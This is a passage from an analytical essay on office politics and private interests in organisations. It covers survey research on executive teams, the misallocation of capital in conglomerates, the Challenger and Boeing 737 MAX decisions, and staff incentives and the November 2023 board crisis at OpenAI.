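Shepherd and colleagues also looked at what might have protected some teams, including shared power, which they measured on a scale from 1 (the chief executive decided alone) to 4 (the whole team decided together). Politics did significant harm only below a score of 2.95, almost exactly the point at which the chief executive consulted most or all of the team. This agrees with what Eisenhardt and Bourgeois had seen in California.

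Teamwork protected decisions better. The researchers measured it with nine questions, such as whether executives helped each other meet deadlines and warned each other when their actions would affect someone else's work. Above a score of 4.55 out of 7, politics had no significant effect on the quality of decisions. The average team scored 5.00, so at a typical company in the sample the harm was too small to detect. Once the researchers accounted for teamwork, shared power no longer clearly affected the harm.

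Agreement about the company's goals did not clearly help teams cope with politics. Shepherd and colleagues had expected executives who wanted the same things to trust each other's motives and retaliate less. The estimated effect was in the expected direction but could easily have been due to chance. A team that disagrees about goals may therefore cope no worse than one that agrees, provided its members cooperate and share information.

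Teams with more politics tended to have much worse teamwork (the correlation was −0.47), and lobbying behind colleagues' backs may well have damaged it. If so, comparing teams with equally good teamwork hides part of the harm. Once the researchers included the team's features, the coefficient for politics shrank from −0.26 to −0.15 and was no longer statistically significant. Those features may explain the poor decisions better than politics does, or politics may lead to poor decisions by damaging the team. The data can't separate these explanations because everyone filled in the questionnaires after the decision.

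Some boards of directors only supervise executives, while others also advise them and give them a place to settle disputes. *Playing Politics* found weak evidence that politics does less harm to acquisitions when the board is closely involved. If board involvement made no difference, a result at least this strong would still occur by chance about 7 times in 100. Boards may also involve themselves more at companies that are already well run, which could explain the result.

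In the same study, politics was more common in teams whose members disagreed about the company's goals and how to reach them. It was less common in teams with a strong sense of belonging, though belonging mattered less when views differed widely. People who sincerely think a deal is a mistake may therefore lobby covertly to stop it. At the computer companies, conflict had turned into politics only under a dominant chief executive. Lou and colleagues did not measure how power was distributed, so their results cannot confirm or contradict that finding.

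Some researchers think politics can be useful. Private bargaining may win support for a necessary change or get round a pointless rule, and later studies by Elbanna and others have linked what they call positive politics to more creative decisions. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Researchers who ask in a questionnaire whether colleagues distorted information will find mostly harmful behaviour, while those who ask whether colleagues built support for a proposal will count a good deal of ordinary management as politics. In Levinthal and Pham's simulation, too, the useful contests took place in the open.

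### What executives remember

Most of this research, like the Nokia interviews, relies on what executives remember after they know how a decision turned out. They may remember a private lunch between two colleagues as a plot if the decision failed, but as good preparation if it succeeded.

Bias of this kind could produce the whole pattern. Suppose executives make 100 decisions, of which 50 succeed and 50 fail, and politics is present in 25 of each, so it makes no difference to the outcome. After the failures, executives report all 25 political decisions and also remember politics in 5 where there was none. After the successes, they report only 15 of the 25.

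| | Failed | Succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives report politics | 30 | 15 | 67% |
| Executives report no politics | 20 | 35 | 36% |

A researcher who trusted these reports would conclude that politics nearly doubles the risk of failure. Asking a second executive to judge the outcome does not remove the bias, because the executive who describes the process also knows what happened. Shepherd and colleagues chose decisions old enough for the results to be visible, which made the ratings of quality more meaningful but left more time for the results to bias executives' memories of the process. Following decisions over time, as Dean and Sharfman did, protects better against this bias, as long as executives describe the process before they learn the result.

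Other weaknesses could make politics look less harmful than it is. In the British survey, the executives who rated the decisions had also helped to make them, and their average rating was 5.68 out of 7. One of the three questions was how good the decision had been relative to its original intent. If a faction pushed through a project for its own benefit and got what it wanted, a member of that faction could truthfully rate the decision highly, so a clear case of internal capture could count as a success.

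In addition, 59 per cent of the executives who described their company's politics were chief executives. A dominant chief executive may not know about meetings held behind his back. He may also see nothing political in telling one vice-president what he keeps from another. Alpha's president did this habitually, which led his vice-presidents to start meeting without him, and a survey of the president alone might have recorded a harmonious team.

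The study of acquisitions has a similar problem. Only 24 of the 109 companies supplied a second executive, so at most of them the same person described the politics and judged the deal. Lou and colleagues added accounting results, which don't depend on anyone's memory, but return on assets covers the whole company, so it reflects much besides one acquisition. They also tried a statistical method for separating cause from effect. The method requires a factor that changes the amount of politics without affecting the acquisition's success in any other way, and the factors they had were only weakly related to politics.

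Poor performance may also lead to politics, as it seems to have done at Neutron. *How much does performance matter in strategic decision making?* reports a survey of 286 Egyptian managers in which high-performing companies made their decisions more rationally and less politically. The study treats good performance as the cause. A company with growing profits can give most departments what they ask for, but managers at a shrinking company have to fight over what is left. The same correlation would appear if politics caused the poor performance. Shepherd and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not eliminate it, by studying single decisions and allowing for earlier profits.

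Companies that answer such surveys may also be unusual. About 2 per cent of those that Shepherd and colleagues approached ended up in the study. The researchers found no significant differences between these companies and the rest in sales, profits, industry or number of employees. But each company had to provide two senior executives willing to discuss the same decision, and a team in open conflict might find that hard. Companies that had gone out of business could not take part, so if politics ruins some firms, the study leaves out the worst cases.

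The surveys therefore provide fairly consistent evidence that executives associate politics with somewhat worse decisions, but much weaker evidence that removing the politics would have improved those decisions. They also cannot show how often internal capture occurs, because people loyal to the company lobby in private too.

### How a weak division gets too much money

Company accounts show where money went without relying on anyone's memory. To maximise profit, a company with several divisions should invest each additional dollar in the division where it will earn the most. In 2000 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published a model of how office politics can direct money to divisions where it will earn less.

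In their model, division heads can spend time either running their business or strengthening their bargaining position, for example by looking for another job. The latter is a form of influence activity. The head of a weak division gives up less output by doing it, because an hour of good management produces less there. He therefore does more of it than the head of a strong division, and the chief executive has to offer him something to stay and concentrate on his work.

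Suppose a division manager wants something worth $100,000 to him. The chief executive could pay him a bonus, which would cost the shareholders $100,000. Or she could move $2 million of investment to his division from a stronger one, and he would be just as happy because he would enjoy running a larger business. But if the money would have earned 12 per cent a year in the stronger division and earns only 4 per cent in his, the shareholders lose $160,000 a year.

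An owner who ran the company herself would pay the bonus, but a hired chief executive may prefer to move the investment. If she holds 1 per cent of the shares, the transfer costs her only $1,600 a year, whereas the bonus would come out of a budget she could otherwise spend as she liked. In the model, therefore, a self-interested division head distorts investment only if the chief executive's interests also differ from the shareholders'. Scharfstein and Stein described the result as a kind of socialism inside the company, with strong divisions subsidising weak ones.

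Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales published a related theory in the same year and tested it with data on diversified American companies from 1980 to 1993. In their theory, division heads avoid projects whose profits they would have to share with other divisions, and headquarters can't order them to cooperate. Headquarters may therefore give a weak division more money so that its head has less reason to avoid those projects.

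They found that money tended to go to better opportunities when a company's divisions were similar in size and prospects. As the divisions became more different, more of it went to worse ones. Companies with more varied divisions were also worth less on the stock market. This seemed to help explain why diversified companies were worth less than their divisions would have been as separate firms, by 13 to 15 per cent according to a 1995 estimate by Philip Berger and Eli Ofek.

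### Were diversified companies different to begin with?

The gap in value might have existed before the companies diversified. A firm whose original business is declining has good reason to buy another, and investors will value that firm low whether or not its divisions quarrel. In 2002 José Campa and Simi Kedia examined this possibility with three statistical methods. Once they allowed for the characteristics that lead firms to diversify, the gap always shrank and sometimes reversed in favour of diversified firms.

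Judith Chevalier found a similar problem with the evidence on investment. She examined how pairs of companies that later merged had invested while they were still separate. Their investment already showed some of the patterns that researchers had interpreted as one division subsidising another. Independent companies don't subsidise each other, so something else must have produced those patterns.

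A division's opportunities are also hard to measure. Researchers usually estimate them by comparing the stock market value of independent companies in the same industry with the cost of replacing those companies' assets. If investors value chemical companies highly, researchers assume that a conglomerate's chemical division has good prospects too. But that division may make an old product with little demand, and headquarters may be right to invest little in it. In 2001 Toni Whited corrected for errors in this measure and no longer found evidence that diversified companies invested badly.

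Later work supports part of the original claim. Robert Gertner, Eric Powers and David Scharfstein compared how divisions invested before and after they became independent companies. Investment responded more strongly to the industry's prospects after the separation, mainly where the division had been in a different line of business from its parent. However, companies choose when to separate a division and may do so when its needs have changed, which could also explain the difference.

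Oguzhan Ozbas and Scharfstein found in 2010 that divisions in unrelated industries responded less to their opportunities than comparable independent firms did. The difference was larger where top managers owned little of the company. Scharfstein and Stein's model predicts this pattern, because a chief executive with few shares bears little of the cost of a bad investment. Errors in the researchers' estimates of each division's prospects would less easily explain it, unless those errors were larger at companies whose managers owned few shares.

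### Who gets the money

Comparisons between companies always leave some differences unmeasured. Markus Glaser, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Zacharias Sautner avoided many of these in 2013 by studying a single multinational conglomerate. They obtained its planned and actual allocations to each business unit, surveyed the units' managers, and looked at what happened when the company unexpectedly had extra cash.

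When new money arrived, the more powerful managers received more of it and increased their investment more than their less connected colleagues did. The researchers could see how the allocation changed because they had the original plans. The powerful managers' units later performed worse and were less productive. This makes it less likely that they received more money because they were skilled managers with better projects.

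A unit's performance can fall even when extra money is well spent. Suppose a unit earns 12 per cent on $10 million and receives another $5 million, on which it earns 6 per cent. Its average return falls to 10 per cent, but the extra investment may still be worthwhile if the company can borrow at 5 per cent. The money is misallocated if another unit could have earned 9 per cent on it, because the company then earns $150,000 a year less than it could have. Glaser and his colleagues judged that the powerful managers had invested too much. Their evidence is among the most direct available, but it comes from one company.

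Also in 2013, Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura studied division heads at S&P 500 companies. Those with social ties to the chief executive, such as a shared university or past employer, received more capital. These ties mattered more than formal signs of influence, such as seniority or a seat on the board.

In companies with weak oversight, social ties between chief executives and division heads were associated with worse investment and a lower company value. Where headquarters had difficulty learning what was going on in the divisions, these ties were associated with better investment and a higher value. A chief executive who has known a division head for twenty years may give him money out of favouritism, or because she can tell when he is exaggerating and so can judge his proposals better.

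Yuhai Xuan's 2009 study also contradicts the simple idea that new chief executives favour their old colleagues. Many of them had made their careers in one part of the company, and after they took over, the divisions where they had never worked received significantly more capital than their old ones. The difference was greater when the new chief executive had less authority or the other divisions had more bargaining power.

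Xuan concluded that the new leaders were using the budget to win the cooperation of powerful managers who had no reason to be loyal to them. That fits Scharfstein and Stein's account better than a desire to help old friends, because in both cases a chief executive uses other people's capital to buy support. Investment was also less efficient under chief executives with this narrower kind of experience. But some of the pattern has an innocent explanation. The new leader's old division may have been generously funded for years, and the leader would know from working there if it had fewer good projects left.

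## Were well-known safety failures caused by private interests?

After a fatal accident, investigators can compel people to testify and can publish internal messages, so outsiders can sometimes follow a bad decision hour by hour. Company accounts give less detail, because they record who received money but not what anyone said to get it. Two of the best-documented cases are the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in 1986, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The documents only partly support the common claim that managers in both cases overruled engineers for money.

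### The night before Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle Challenger. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments and sealed the joints against hot gas with rubber O-rings. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. NASA classed the seals as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. President Reagan appointed an inquiry under William Rogers, a former Secretary of State. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the evening before the launch from testimony.

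On 27 January 1986 crosswinds stopped the Challenger launch, and NASA moved it to 9.38 the next morning. The forecast for that hour was 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). A Marshall manager asked Thiokol whether the cold was a worry, and its engineers in Utah decided that it was.

They said so in a telephone conference at 5.45 p.m., Florida time. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood them to be recommending a delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they had only raised questions that needed study. Lovingood suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston, but Reinartz decided not to.

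At 8.45 p.m. a larger group joined a second call from Utah, Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold rubber hardens and seals more slowly, and compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. On the flight at 53°F, gas had blown past the first O-ring and blackened the grease. Somebody objected that gas had also got past on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had been much worse, but he couldn't quantify the danger. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

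Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, his counterpart at Thiokol, for his view. Kilminster backed the engineers. Mulloy disputed their reasoning, and George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line.

The break lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were not getting through. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason, Kilminster and one other vice-president then decided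 among themselves, and Lund and Kilminster reversed the positions they had taken an hour earlier.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. He said that cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. He added that the first ring could lose three times as much material as it ever had and still seal, and that there was a second ring behind it. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The people in Alabama and Florida did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected.

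Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters from rough seas, and did not mention the O-rings. Challenger took off late the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later.

### A customer and its supplier

The Rogers inquiry concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". It also found that managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems to themselves. In 1985 Marshall placed a formal restriction on launches because of damage to the seals, and Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, knew about the restriction or the waivers. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had heard about the 53°F limit.

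NASA had promised routine, economical space flight and planned 24 missions a year by 1990. Nine missions in 1985 had already strained its staff, and the agency had scheduled 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission thought commitments to customers, such as the owners of commercial satellites, may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns.

Thiokol had money at stake too. It was negotiating its next booster contract when Challenger was lost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*, and NASA had announced the previous December that it would open part of the contract after that to other companies. The Los Angeles Times (1986), citing an official study, reported that the seals had leaked more than 25 times, yet Thiokol had never paid a penalty for these faults and was eligible for an incentive fee of about $75 million. A mission failure could cost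 it $10 million of its fee, according to the GAO, the federal audit office. If Thiokol's managers had put the chance of disaster at one in a hundred, the expected penalty would have been only $100,000.

Thiokol's wish to keep its NASA contract may not explain why it approved the Challenger launch. Losing a shuttle would have harmed the booster maker far more than the contract's penalty clause, and participants who testified about the half-hour break before the approval described a discussion of seals and temperatures, not contracts. The wish to keep the contract was a private interest from the shuttle programme's point of view, but keeping NASA as a customer was a company goal for Thiokol. Its managers may therefore have misjudged the risk without putting themselves ahead of the company.

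### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster because it looked like ordinary misconduct, with managers breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule. She changed her mind in the archives, as she told Columbia Magazine for its article *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She published her account in 1996 and summarised it in a 1998 article, *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, where she called the launch a mistake rather than misconduct and found that nobody had broken NASA's rules.

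Her explanation, the normalisation of deviance, begins in 1977. When a seal first behaved in a way its designers had not predicted, engineers treated the risk as higher. They looked for a cause, ran tests, concluded that the seal still had enough margin and recommended flying. The next few flights usually came back undamaged. When damage reappeared, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design, so the range of acceptable damage gradually widened. Each step seemed reasonable, partly because the shuttle was a new design and everyone expected some wear on a reusable vehicle.

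Senior officials could not easily notice the trend. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so they relied on summaries from the people who worked on each one. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work can hide a problem even if nobody intends it to.

On the last evening, the same habits worked against the engineers. NASA expected numbers, but Thiokol's staff had divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors in them that contradicted the argument for delay. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening its staff were trying to prove the booster would fail. They could not, and he did not notice until days later that the burden of proof had switched.

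The evidence Thiokol's engineers needed already existed, but nobody charted it on 27 January. After the Challenger accident, the inquiry's staff compared temperature with damage on every flight. All four flights with O-rings below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. According to Vaughan, all but one of the engineers left the conference expecting more damage, not a catastrophe.

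### Which explanation fits better?

The two accounts disagree about whether the managers followed the rules. Mulloy testified that the cold broke no launch criterion, so he had no need to tell Aldrich, and Vaughan agrees that the managers followed procedure. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that Reinartz "may have violated" a directive by not reporting the conference to Moore. Neither conclusion shows by itself why the managers stayed silent, because a manager can break a rule for innocent reasons or hide something by following a rule that lets him say nothing.

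For years before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers had jointly accepted the risk and recommended flying. If private gain had driven those earlier launches, people with little to gain should have opposed them. Boisjoly himself testified that some test results had made him comfortable with continuing to fly in normal temperatures. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after years of accepting that foam broke off the fuel tank during launch. Other managers were in charge by then, so the pattern did not depend on the ambitions of the people who launched Challenger.

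The House committee also put more blame on poor technical decisions made over years than on poor communication on one night. It noted that at least one detailed briefing on the seals had reached NASA headquarters, and that nobody had suggested grounding the fleet. This fits Vaughan's account, although the committee found that NASA and Thiokol had put schedules and cost ahead of safety.

Her explanation fits the half-hour break less well. Until then engineers and managers at Thiokol had agreed, and afterwards they were divided roughly by rank. The managers had some technical grounds for changing their minds. Mason recalled tests in which rings with large pieces cut out had still sealed. But the managers had no new results on the effects of cold, and they changed their recommendation only after their customer attacked it.

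Even so, a wish to please the customer is only one possible reason for the reversal. Lund testified that Hardy's remark made him wonder what he had missed. An engineer might react the same way to criticism from an expert with no power over his company. The years of accepted damage are therefore better evidence of habit and shared error than of private gain. Thiokol's dependence on NASA probably contributed to the reversal, but we can't separate its influence from that of honest doubt using the testimony.

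### The 737 MAX and Airbus

In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more fuel-efficient engines. Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, said in February 2011 that Boeing would respond with an entirely new aircraft. In July American Airlines ordered 260 jets from Airbus and 200 from Boeing, and in August Boeing's board instead approved new engines for the 737, a design from the 1960s. Boeing changed its plan so soon after a major customer turned to Airbus that rivalry very likely caused the change.

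The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. It first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to low speeds and gave it more control over the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Before both crashes, a sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

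Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course, without time in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training, which would have come to $150 million on the 150 aircraft Southwest ordered in December 2011. Even a united, loyal leadership would have wanted to avoid the requirement, because airlines that had to pay for training would have found the Airbus A320neo more attractive.

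Rivalry can explain why Boeing chose an old airframe, worked to a tight schedule and aimed for minimal training, but not why MCAS relied on a single sensor. Using both sensors would have helped protect the aircraft and the company, and Boeing's revised software now compares their readings.

### What Boeing kept quiet

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) listed production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the report's main factors.

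Minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could increase the work of certification and training. Staff proposed describing it to outsiders as part of an existing system. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Regulators' guidance assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had not given the FAA this test result.

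In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, found that MCAS could operate at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In a 2021 settlement Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided on pilot training, and that those officials therefore left MCAS out of their final report. Pilots' manuals also omitted it.

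Forkner had something of a personal stake. In a 2014 email he predicted that he would be blamed for costing Boeing tens of millions of dollars if it had to provide simulator training. But when prosecutors charged him with fraud, his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

Senior executives had more money at stake. Boeing tied much of their pay to its financial results and share price, and it spent about $43 billion buying back shares between 2013 and early 2019. Dennis Muilenburg, who was chief executive during both crashes, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. These incentives gave executives a motive to favour cost and schedule, but they don't connect anyone's pay to a particular decision about MCAS.

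Misleading a regulator to save the company money is also different from internal capture. If Boeing's leaders knew the facts and approved the silence because it helped sales, they were deceiving the public on the company's behalf. It looks more like capture if staff kept those facts from them. The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee's investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. This may be true, but an executive under investigation would have good reason to say it even if it were false.

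Other investigators put more emphasis on error. Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including the design of MCAS, a wrongly calibrated sensor, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to MCAS alone, without the confusing alarms that a failed sensor also sets off. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not fixed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. FAA staff had no stake in the Southwest discount, though they depended on Boeing for much of their information, and Boeing employees carried out some certification work on the FAA's behalf.

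### What the courts settled

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for conspiring to defraud the FAA. About $1.77 billion of this went to airlines and $500 million to the families of the dead. The criminal fine was $243.6 million. The Justice Department stated in the agreement that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct, a conclusion many of the families rejected.

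Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for neglecting safety. A Delaware judge let the central claim proceed in September 2021, noting that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. A year later Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle regulators' charges that they had misled investors about the MAX after the crashes. Neither admitted nor denied the findings.

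In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal in December. In 2025 the two sides replaced it with a $1.1 billion agreement with no guilty plea, and in November the same judge reluctantly dismissed the charge. That month a civil jury in Chicago awarded more than $28 million to the family of a passenger on the second flight. Boeing had already accepted responsibility for that crash, so the jurors decided only how much it should pay.

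These outcomes are weak evidence about motive. Companies settle to limit costs as well as to avoid disclosing embarrassing evidence, and Forkner's acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

### The five tests

Neither case passes all five tests for telling internal interests from outside competition.

| Test | Challenger | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Did the hurry continue when no rival was close? | Yes, under NASA's own schedule | Can't tell; Airbus was close throughout |
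| Did people with the same evidence divide by what they stood to gain? | Managers and engineers divided, but their jobs differed too | Unclear; few people had all the evidence |
| Did anyone keep bad news from the deciders? | Yes, perhaps within the rules | Yes, from the FAA and possibly from Boeing's leaders |
| Was the choice poor by the organisation's own goals, on the estimates of the time? | Yes on the engineers' view, no on the managers' | Probably, if anyone had combined the known risks |
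| Did personal stakes change while rivalry stayed the same? | No | No |

Whether avoiding simulator training served Boeing's own goals depends on probabilities that nobody seems to have worked out. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion. If requiring the training had cost Boeing only the $150 million discount for Southwest, even a 1 per cent chance of such a loss would have justified it, provided the training prevented the crashes. If the requirement had cost $1 billion in discounts and lost orders, the chance would have had to be above 5 per cent.

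Delaying Challenger's launch by a few hours would have caused little disruption, and Thiokol's engineers had first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. But Mulloy pointed out that a firm limit of 53°F might ground the shuttle until April. The shuttle had already flown 24 successful missions without such a limit, so a manager loyal to NASA could reasonably have asked for strong evidence before accepting one.

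Both cases come closest to passing the test of whether staff kept bad news from decision-makers, but this is also the test on which different causes are hardest to tell apart. Mulloy may have said nothing to Aldrich because his procedures treated the matter as closed, because he feared another delay, or because he was protecting his project's reputation, and the telephone call would have sounded the same whatever the reason. At Boeing, staff who played down MCAS might have been trying to beat Airbus, avoid blame, or spare pilots a course that the staff thought unnecessary.

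Inquiries tend to favour explanations that involve blame, partly because investigators work with hindsight. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, describes the Rogers inquiry's verdict as a failure to prevent a "predictable accident", although most of the engineers who opposed the launch had not predicted one. Investigators can also have their own interests. The Democratic majority's staff, for example, wrote the House report on the 737 MAX. But in 1986 the House Committee on Science and Technology admitted that Congress had helped create the pressure on NASA and had taken successful flights as a sign that all was well.

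Vaughan reduced this bias by reconstructing the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards, including those made before flights that landed safely. She found much the same reasoning before the successes as before the disaster. A similar study of Boeing would need records of how the company assessed other new systems in the same years, including those that never failed.

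## Who stands to gain inside AI companies, and who decides?

Boeing had to publish what it paid its top executives, but AI start-ups are private and normally disclose much less. OpenAI is the main exception. Elon Musk, who helped found it in 2015, sued it, and its leaders had to testify about their wealth in spring 2026. Greg Brockman, another founder and now OpenAI's president, testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). In 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit laboratory, he had written in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Local News Matters reported that he told the court a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile.

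A stake of that size shows a motive, but it does not show that the motive caused any decision. Someone who sincerely expects AI to do a great deal of good would also keep his shares and want to launch products quickly.

### What people can gain

Staff at a private company have to wait for a stock-market listing or a tender offer, an arranged sale to investors, before they can sell their shares. By August 2026 OpenAI had completed a tender offer of nearly $7 billion at a valuation of up to $852 billion, and some employees had made more than $10 million, according to 凤凰网's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

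An upcoming chance to sell shares can make staff care more about the price at the time of the sale than about the company's future. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of shares and can sell $2 million of them next month. Delaying a product would cut next month's price by 10 per cent but raise the company's long-run value by 5 per cent. If she could not sell, she would gain $250,000 from the delay. If she does sell, the delay loses her $200,000 on the shares she sells and gains her $150,000 on the rest, leaving her $50,000 worse off.

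Companies can also use shares to keep former staff quiet. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing shares already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, although he said the shares made up at least 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox published the terms, OpenAI dropped them, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. Cases like these show that a large stake doesn't determine what its owner will do, but people who stayed quiet to keep their shares are much harder to count.

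Career incentives also favour shipping products, because an engineer can point to the people using a new feature but can't easily show that delaying one prevented an accident. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". A month later, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, wrote in a public letter that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. But Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that the company promoted people for having good ideas and carrying them out, that skill at office politics counted for less than elsewhere, and that more people worked on safety than outsiders assumed. Both men had a partial view of the company, since Leike had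 lost an argument over resources and soon joined Anthropic, while French-Owen had helped launch a product.

| Group | Possible gain from moving fast | Possible gain from delay or alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with shares | A higher price at the next sale | Avoiding an accident that would sink the shares |
| Product and sales teams | Bonuses, promotion, bigger budgets | Less blame for a faulty launch |
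| Researchers | Computing power, credit for being first | Time for work with no immediate product |
| Safety and policy staff | Shares, influence over what ships | Larger teams, a veto, credit for having warned |
| Founders and chief executives | Control, fame, cheaper capital | Trust from regulators and customers |
| Outside directors | A quiet life and a secure seat | A reputation for independence |

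Most safety staff stand to gain from both caution and the company's growth, because they also own shares. A researcher whose reputation rests on a danger has some reason to overestimate it, just as a head of sales has some reason to overlook it. Outside directors often own no shares, so the share price doesn't bias their decisions, but they also lose no money if those decisions ruin the company.

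### November 2023

In 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money and left the nonprofit's board in control of it. Investors and staff had to accept that OpenAI's charter "always comes first", even if they lost their stakes as a result (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*). Four years later, the board consisted of three people who worked at OpenAI (Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and three who did not (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley).

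On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman then resigned. The directors said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

Their reasons came out more fully in court. Toner testified to a pattern of behaviour, rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). McCauley described a "culture of lying" that had spread down from Altman (Sarkari Forms). Sutskever said that he had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, "for a long time", and that Altman's conduct did not serve any grand goal, including safe AI (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Altman testified in response that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had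 not tried to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

Lawyers had already questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* describes how the board built its case against Altman. At the request of one or more outside directors, probably D'Angelo, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. One section concerned what Altman had supposedly told her about the safety review of a new model, but Sutskever had not asked the other executive involved and did not know whether the review had taken place. He had also repeated Murati's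 second-hand account of why Altman left an earlier job without checking it with the colleague who told her. He now described second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

The dismissal put a tender offer in doubt. Investors were preparing to buy shares from staff at a reported valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation in a sale that spring. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million in April could expect to sell them for about $3 million.

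Over the weekend investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, extended the offer to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to leave. The head of the software company Salesforce promised to match the pay of OpenAI researchers who joined his company instead. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter saying they might go to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman.

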